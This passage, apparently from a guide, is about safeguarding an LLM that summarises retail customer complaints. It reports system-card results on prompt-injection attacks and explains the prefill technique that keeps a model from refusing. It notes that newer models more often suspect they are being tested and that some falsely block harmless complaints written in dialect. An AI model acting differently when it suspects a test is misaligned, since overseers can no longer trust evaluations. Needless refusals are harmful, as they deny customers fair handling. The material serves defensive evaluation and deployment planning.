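so L must be at least 5.3 times B. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, it must be 23 times B. Help with a weapon clears either bar easily, but an insult that one trained employee reads may not, if the alternative is to lose a customer's complaint.

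Blocking is only one possible response to an alarm. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 stop a cybersecurity or biology request, a different Claude model answers it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version of the same model for organisations in these fields that pass a verification process. This eases the burden on large laboratories, but probably helps students and small firms less.

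Better filters can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and, by its own assessment, the safeguards are equally robust. The retailer has an easier solution than either company because it can send a flagged complaint to a person, so a false alarm only delays the complaint. This is still unfair if the delays fall mainly on people who write in dialect, as in the invented results, where the system declined or blocked 18% of their harmless complaints.

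### What system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. In the one for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model handled harmful requests at least as safely as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra scored 99.79% for resistance to instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks of the same kind and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

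The two Astra figures are closer than they look, because a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce 8.5% over 15 independent attempts. The choice of model makes a much larger difference. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that later Gray Swan results for 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model.

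Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 also reports results on bias and integrity, which were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. The model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and rarely refused harmless requests, but its answers to harmful ones were slightly less safe, mainly on illegal drugs. The retailer can't tell from these results whether its own labels treat Andrew and Ahmed alike.

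OpenAI's safety overview of Astra gives no separate result for structured output. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports a minor decline in resistance to a related technique, "prefill", where the caller writes the beginning of the model's answer. Like a token mask, a prefill can prevent the model from opening with a refusal. Without results for enforced formats, an operator can't assume that a good score in free text carries over, since Zhang and colleagues found models that were fairly safe in prose but dangerous when restricted to code.

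The system prompt also affects the results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The retailer uses the API, so it has to write and test its own instructions.

Test results may also make the newest models look better than they are. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the two models' real behaviour harder to predict. Real complaints with the personal details removed make better test material than obviously artificial ones. Scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw some decline in the safeguard scores but suspected that the model was often right and the scoring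 rules wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider is responsible for meeting these requirements. It is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A business that uses somebody else's high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

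Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test their models adversarially and document the tests. Insults and biased records are not among the four risks that Waibl and colleagues list from the accompanying Code of Practice, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

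The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

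The list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers, but not sorting customer complaints. The retailer could therefore come under Article 15 if it used the records to rate its couriers or shop staff. It should decide before release whether to allow that use, because managers may otherwise start it without asking.

### Release conditions for the complaint system

On the invented results, the retailer could release the records to staff once it has dealt with the insults and guesses, but it should not connect them to automatic refunds. Testers reached four of their five goals for changing a sentiment label, and a refund would give customers a reason to learn how. The conditions for release could be:

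- Staff see the original complaint beside each summary, and no program or model acts on the summary.
- Every record passes the validator, and a failure of the mask produces an error.
- New adaptive testers, limited to as many attempts as one customer may make, get no insult or guess about ethnicity past the filters.
- Staff have read the 18 dialect complaints that the system declined or blocked, and the retailer has fixed the cause. Until then, a person reads every declined complaint within one working day.
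- A named employee can switch off the summary field without stopping the rest of the system.

Before anyone relies on the records, the retailer can run the system on real complaints without showing ordinary staff its output. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% this way over a month of production traffic. The retailer could then release the system for 5% of complaints and extend it to more if the results hold.

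After release, these signals deserve attention:

| Signal | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More cut-off or invalid records | Attack on the format, or a software change | Rerun the fixed tests and inspect the inputs |
| More "not_recorded" results for one courier | Instructions in delivery notes | Have a person read that courier's complaints |
| Sudden rise or fall in filter alarms | New attack, changed filter or changed model | Compare a sample from before and after |
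| Many similar complaints from one sender | Someone searching for a weakness | Limit submissions |
| More declined complaints in one dialect or language | Unequal treatment | Send them all to a person and retest |

A fall in alarms can be as important as a rise, because a successful attack on the filter may set off few alarms. Staff should also read a random sample of accepted records. If they read 200 records a month, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure that month when 1% of records are bad, but only an 18% chance when 0.1% are. Reports from colleagues who come across insults will often reveal rare failures sooner.

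A person should take over whenever the model declines, a filter raises an alarm, two checks disagree, or the next step is hard to undo. If 8% of 10,000 monthly complaints meet one of these conditions, staff will have to handle about 38 per working day. The retailer has to plan for that number because overloaded staff start to approve records without reading them, and an attacker could fill the queue on purpose. If a second confirmed insult reaches staff within a week, the named employee should switch off the summaries and let staff work from the original complaints until the testers have found the cause.
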